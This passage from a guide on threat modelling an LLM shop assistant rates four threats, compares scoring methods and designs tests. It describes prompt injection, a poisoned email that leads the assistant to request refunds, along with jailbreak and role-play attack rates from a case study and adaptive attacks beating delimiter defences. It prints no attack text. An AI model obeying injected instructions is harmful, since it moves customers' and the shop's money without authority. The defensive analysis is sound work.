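Their criticism also applies to part of Progent's result. The 1.0% came from the benchmark's ready-made attacks, and a language model wrote the policies, so a better attack might get through more often when nobody reviews the changes. The dispatcher's ownership check doesn't have this weakness, because no wording in an email can change who placed an order.

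## Rating the threats and testing the defences

The shop probably can't build every control at once, so the team has to decide which threats to deal with first, and later check that the controls work. Four threats are useful examples: a prompt that runs up the bill, an agent loop started by a stranger's email, a flood of requests from false accounts, and an email that causes a refund.

### Likelihood times impact

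Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means that the attack takes significant resources and no public tool exists for it, while 5 means that automated tools make it easy for a beginner. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low. (A chart caption in the paper reserves "critical" for scores above 20, but the text and the worked example both include 20.)

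The paper's impact scale runs from slightly worse answers to catastrophes such as leaked personal data. The shop needs a scale based on its own losses, and should use whichever column gives the higher number.

| Impact | Money lost in a day | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $10 | Hardly anybody notices |
| 2 | Under $100 | Some customers get no answer |
| 3 | Under $1,000 | Everybody loses the assistant for up to a day |
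| 4 | Under $10,000 | Everybody loses the assistant for several days |
| 5 | $10,000 or more | Many customers' private data gets out |

The next table rates each threat twice, for the original design and for a design with the limits and checks from the earlier sections.

| Threat | Likelihood | Original impact | Original score | Impact with controls | Score with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
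| Costly prompt | 5 | 4 | 20, critical | 1 | 5, low |
| Agent loop | 3 | 4 | 12, high | 2 | 6, medium |
| False-account flood | 3 | 4 | 12, high | 2 | 6, medium |
| Poisoned-email refund | 4 | 5 | 20, critical | 1 | 4, low |

Any customer can type a costly prompt, so its likelihood is 5. One account could spend up to $7,200 a day in the original design, but the daily limit reduces that to $1. The loop and the flood take more preparation, and both could use the shop's whole token quota. The email gets a 4 for likelihood, as a similar attack did in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's case study. One email listing twenty expensive orders could cost the shop $10,000, but with all the checks in place, it can only cause refunds that the shop already owes.

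The controls reduce the impacts but not the likelihoods. People can still send the prompt and the email as easily as before, but doing so achieves much less.

These scores are rough. Rating the loop's likelihood 2 instead of 3 would lower its original score from high to medium. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and that they haven't tested whether different analysts agree. Two people at the shop could rate each threat separately, then discuss any ratings that differ by more than one.

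Multiplying likelihood by impact also gives rare disasters low scores. An attack with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 scores 5, the same as the costly prompt after the shop has limited its cost to a dollar. The team should look at every threat with an impact of 5, whatever its total score.

The likelihood scale also has gaps. It measures how easy an attack is but not whether anyone would want to attempt it, and it doesn't cover a loop caused by a bug, which needs no attacker. *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) pairs STRIDE with DREAD, an older scheme that considers damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Reproducibility is a useful addition for language models, because an attack that works once may fail on the next ten attempts.

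### The same threats on CVSS

CVSS version 3.1 calculates its base score from eight metrics. Four describe the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether someone else has to do something for it to succeed. The fifth is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The last three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high.

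Applied to the shop's original design, the standard formula gives these scores:

| Threat | Main answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Costly prompt | Simple; needs a customer account; high loss of availability | 6.5 |
| Agent loop | Complex; needs no account; a customer must ask a question; high loss of availability | 5.3 |
| False-account flood | Simple; needs customer accounts; high loss of availability | 6.5 |
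| Poisoned-email refund | Complex; needs no account; a customer must ask a question; damage spreads to the payment system; high loss of integrity | 6.1 |

All four threats are rated medium, so CVSS does little to help the shop choose between them. The flood and the costly prompt get the same score because none of the eight answers depends on how many accounts the attacker has. The refund scores below the costly prompt because the email works only if someone asks the right question, and the base score doesn't measure financial loss. CVSS has optional environmental metrics that let an organisation give more weight to the assets it cares about.

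Moia and colleagues use token wasting, in which somebody runs up a victim's bill, to show how a score changes with the scenario. They explain that the score rose when they rated the threat for a chatbot on the user's own device, because the privileges the attacker needed fell from high to none. The formula does work in that direction. With their other answers for the general threat, the part of the score that measures how easily somebody could carry out the attack is:

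8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × *privileges* × 0.62

The value for privileges is 0.5 if the attacker needs high privileges and 0.85 if the attacker needs none. Changing only this value from 0.5 to 0.85 raises the total score from 6.2 to 6.9.

Their published ratings don't match the explanation, though. The general rating is 6.9 and already assumes that the attacker needs no privileges, while the rating for the user's device is lower, at 4.8. A team can catch this kind of mistake in its own work by storing all eight answers beside each score.

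The OWASP Risk Rating produces odd results for a different reason: it sorts the averages for likelihood and impact into low, medium and high before combining them, with dividing lines at 3 and 6. Moia and colleagues rate one threat 5.8 on both, which gives it a medium rating overall. They rate another 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact, which gives it a high rating. Multiplying the averages instead would put the medium threat above the high one, at 33 to 24. Unlike CVSS, the OWASP method includes the attacker's motive, so it suits the refund better than the CVSS base score does.

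Multiplying likelihood by impact, with impact rated on a dollar scale, is probably the most useful of the three methods for the shop. A CVSS score is worth adding when the team reports a flaw to a supplier.

### OWASP's ranking and the incident record

Checking its list of threats against a published ranking can help a team notice what it has left out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in OWASP's 2026 list, Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third and Unbounded Consumption from tenth to sixth. The refund belongs under Excessive Agency, and the other three threats belong under Unbounded Consumption.

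Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, according to ReversingLabs, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders wanted the data to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote, but they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners' judgement.

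Practitioners and the incident data disagree most about prompt injection, which practitioners put first but which would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP explains the gap by saying that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That could be true, but the count would also be low if few people were trying it, if victims didn't notice, or if someone reported a false refund without finding the email that caused it. The incident data can't show which explanation is right.

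Misinformation had the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, which Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes as the widest gap on the list.

Vulnerability databases list flaws that somebody has found, such as EchoLeak, whether or not anyone exploited them, so the records also don't measure how often attacks happen. A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean more incidents. Invicti links Unbounded Consumption's rise to a change in the entry's focus, from denial of service to attacks that cost the attacker almost nothing and the victim a great deal.

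The shop therefore has little reason to change its ratings to match the list. OWASP ranks risks across all sorts of applications, and a chatbot without tools has hardly any agency to misuse. The shop's costly prompt and poisoned email both score 20, although their OWASP entries are three places apart. The team could instead use the list to check whether it has considered all ten risks. Misinformation, now seventh, would remind it of the invented 60-day returns policy.

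### Turning each threat into a test

A threat's rating with controls in place is a prediction until someone tests those controls. The team should choose the pass mark before running the test, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that the result was good enough. The pass marks below are invented but follow from the limits the shop has already set.

| Threat | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
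| Costly prompt | One account sends a hundred of the largest permitted calls at once, then keeps sending calls for a simulated day | No more than 10 cents in the first burst and $1 in the day |
| Agent loop | A test tool reports that the job is unfinished every time the assistant calls it | The run stops within eight model calls and 20 cents, and the customer gets a message |
| False-account flood | A thousand new accounts send the largest permitted calls while established customers ask about their orders | No more than $50 spent by the new accounts, and 95% of the order queries answered within two seconds of their usual time |
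| Poisoned-email refund | A developer sends the dispatcher refund requests that break each rule in turn, then repeats the attack through the model | No unauthorised refunds |

For most of these tests, the team can replace the real model with a small program that returns prepared outputs and token counts. The program costs nothing to run, and it can request another tool call every time, which a real model might do only occasionally. The team should then do a few runs with the real provider to check that the application's token count matches the bill.

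The team has to measure delay as well as spending, because the shop would pass the flood test on spending but fail it on delay. The new accounts share a pool of $50 a day, which caps their spending. The largest permitted call has 20,000 input tokens and costs 6 cents. At the provider's quota of a million input tokens a minute, the accounts can send 50 such calls a minute, and the pool lasts nearly 17 minutes. During that time, they can use up the whole quota, and established customers get errors. Until the shop reserves part of the quota for those customers, the team should rate the flood's impact as 3, which raises its score with controls from 6 to 9.

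The refund test has to count refunds that the payment system carries out, because the model may generate a message confirming a refund that never happened, or a refund request that the dispatcher rejects. The team should record rejected requests separately, because a sudden rise would show that the model has become easier to manipulate, even though no money has left the shop.

The direct requests should cover another customer's order, an item that hasn't arrived, an inflated amount, and two simultaneous refunds on the same order. Each check is ordinary code that should return the same result for the same input, so it's better to vary the requests than to send one fifty times. Any unauthorised refund is a bug to fix, however rare.

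As well as running each attack without the control, the team should run legitimate requests with it on. A dispatcher that refused every refund would pass every test against the email attack, but it would also deny refunds to customers who had returned their shoes.

### How many attempts are enough

Tests that go through the model need repetition, since the same email can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Suppose the team tries an attack 50 times and it never works. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which:

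(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 50 attempts, *p* is 5.8%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 6%.

| Attempts with no success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 5.8% would be serious for the shop. An attacker who sent 20 such emails, each with an independent 5.8% chance of working, would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. If one of the team's 50 attempts succeeds, the highest plausible rate rises to about 9%.

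Running more attempts is cheap. If each one takes two ordinary calls to the model, 300 attempts cost less than $7. The harder problem is that the calculation applies only to attacks like those the team tried, so even if one badly written email fails 3,000 times, a better one might succeed.

Another reason to put the important rules in code is that they are easier to check there. A developer can read the dispatcher's ownership check in a few minutes, but the team would need thousands of attempts to show that a model follows the refund rule 99.9% of the time, and would have to repeat them whenever the model changed.

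### The STRIDE-AI case study

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report a test of this kind. They built a chatbot on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, to answer questions about a fictional company's products. Its prompts included customers' emails. They wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times. Two reviewers judged the responses independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

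The overall success rate fell from 80% to 15% after two changes. One stripped markup from retrieved documents, and the other put the retrieved text between tags that marked it as a user's email.

| Kind of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Instructions split across an email | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Instructions in retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |

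Some of these figures can't be exact. Ten prompts run three times each give 30 yes-or-no results, so 85% would be 25.5 successes, 75% would be 22.5 and 15% would be 4.5. The overall 15% would be 22.5 successes out of 150. Rounding to the nearest 5% would explain all of them, but the paper doesn't mention rounding. A table of counts, such as "5 of 30", would have made the exact results clear.

The 150 runs also contain less information than 150 different attacks would. If a prompt works once, it will probably work again. With three runs of each prompt, the effective number of independent results is roughly:

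150 / (1 + 2*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If the runs are unrelated, *r* is 0, all 150 count, and the 95% range around the final 15% is about 10% to 22%. If each prompt always gives the same result, *r* is 1, only 50 count, and the range is about 8% to 27%. Even the wider range is far below 80%, so the changes clearly worked against these prompts.

The tags may work much less well against an attacker who adapts. The study used a fixed set of prompts, and no attacker studied the new tags and rewrote the emails to get round them, so the 15% is best read as the success rate of an attacker who doesn't react to the defence. The tags are a form of delimiter, and Nasr and colleagues broke a defence of that type more than 95% of the time with adaptive attacks.

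This makes the rating based on the test less reliable. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2 and left the impact at 5, so the score fell from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium). If an adaptive attacker brought the likelihood back to 4, the score would return to 20. In the shop's table, the refund's score falls because its impact is lower, so rewording the email wouldn't raise the score again.

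The study doesn't report how the changes affected ordinary questions, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say that one chatbot on one model is a limited basis for general claims. The study is still a helpful template because it tested the same attacks before and after the fix, repeated each one and used two reviewers. The shop could copy that design and add honest requests, an attacker who gets several rounds to adapt, and a count of the actions carried out.

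### Threats missing from the list

All these tests cover only the threats the team has thought of. The team can roughly estimate how many it has missed by having two groups analyse the same diagram separately. Suppose one group finds 12 real threats, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's threats, so its 10 may be about half of all the threats, which would make 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16 different threats, so about four would remain that neither group found.

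The estimate is usually too low, because some threats are hard for everyone to see. The three AI-specific methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared all missed excessive agency, so their lists could have matched exactly and still omitted it. It helps if the groups differ, for example if one includes a payment system developer and the other someone from customer service.

Software can do part of the work. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz built a web tool that records the details of a system, looks up entries from OWASP's and MITRE's lists for that type of model, calculates the scores and writes a report. It locks later steps until the user has finished the earlier ones, which could stop a team from skipping the diagram. But a checklist chosen by type of model won't show that the shop's refund credential works on every order, because that permission is set in the payment system. The case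 study measured how well the fixes worked but didn't compare the tool's list of threats with one made by hand.

A team can test any such tool on a system the team already knows well. Suppose the shop has 20 confirmed threats, and a tool lists 60, of which 15 are confirmed and 45 are wrong or irrelevant. Its recall, the share of real threats it found, is 75%. Its precision, the share of its list that was real, is 25%. If somebody needs five minutes to dismiss each wrong or irrelevant threat, that takes nearly four hours. The time may be well spent if the 15 include something the team would have missed, but a tool that finds 15 easy threats and misses the refund is much less useful than the team would expect from its recall. If the tool uses a language model, the team should run it several times, because the list may change between runs.

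### When to reopen the threat model

Ratings and test results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. Tete quotes the Threat Modeling Manifesto's preference for "continuous refinement over a single delivery", but a team with other work to do needs to know which changes require another look. Four should always do so:

- **A new tool.** The team adds it to the tables of credentials and metered parts, and works out what each author of text could gain from it. It should also check what the tool makes possible in combination with the others.
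- **A new model.** Results from repeated attempts don't carry over, so the count starts again from zero. If the new model reasons at length before it answers, the shop's cap of 2,000 output tokens may also cut off honest answers. The checks in the dispatcher need only a quick test, because they don't depend on the model.
- **A new price.** If the provider doubled its prices, the largest permitted call would cost 12 cents, and the 10-cent bucket would always refuse it. If the provider halved them, an account with a full bucket could make three of these calls at once instead of one, and would take more of the quota that everyone shares.
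- **A new source of data.** If the shop lets the assistant read product reviews, everybody who writes a review can put text in front of the model. The team adds them to its list of authors and repeats the email tests with reviews.

The team should also review the threat model after an incident or a near miss, such as a burst of refund requests that the dispatcher refused. It should schedule reviews as well, because a provider may update an AI model without changing its name.

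Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, goes further in comments to ReversingLabs, arguing that nobody can inspect and approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He thinks teams should put less effort into adding controls and more into detecting failures quickly, finding the cause and adapting. He is right that no set of tests covers everything an agent might do, and the shop should watch its logs after release. But monitoring only catches a failure after it happens, when a $500 refund may be hard to recover. The ownership check only compares two account numbers before any money moves, so it doesn't have to predict the agent's behaviour.
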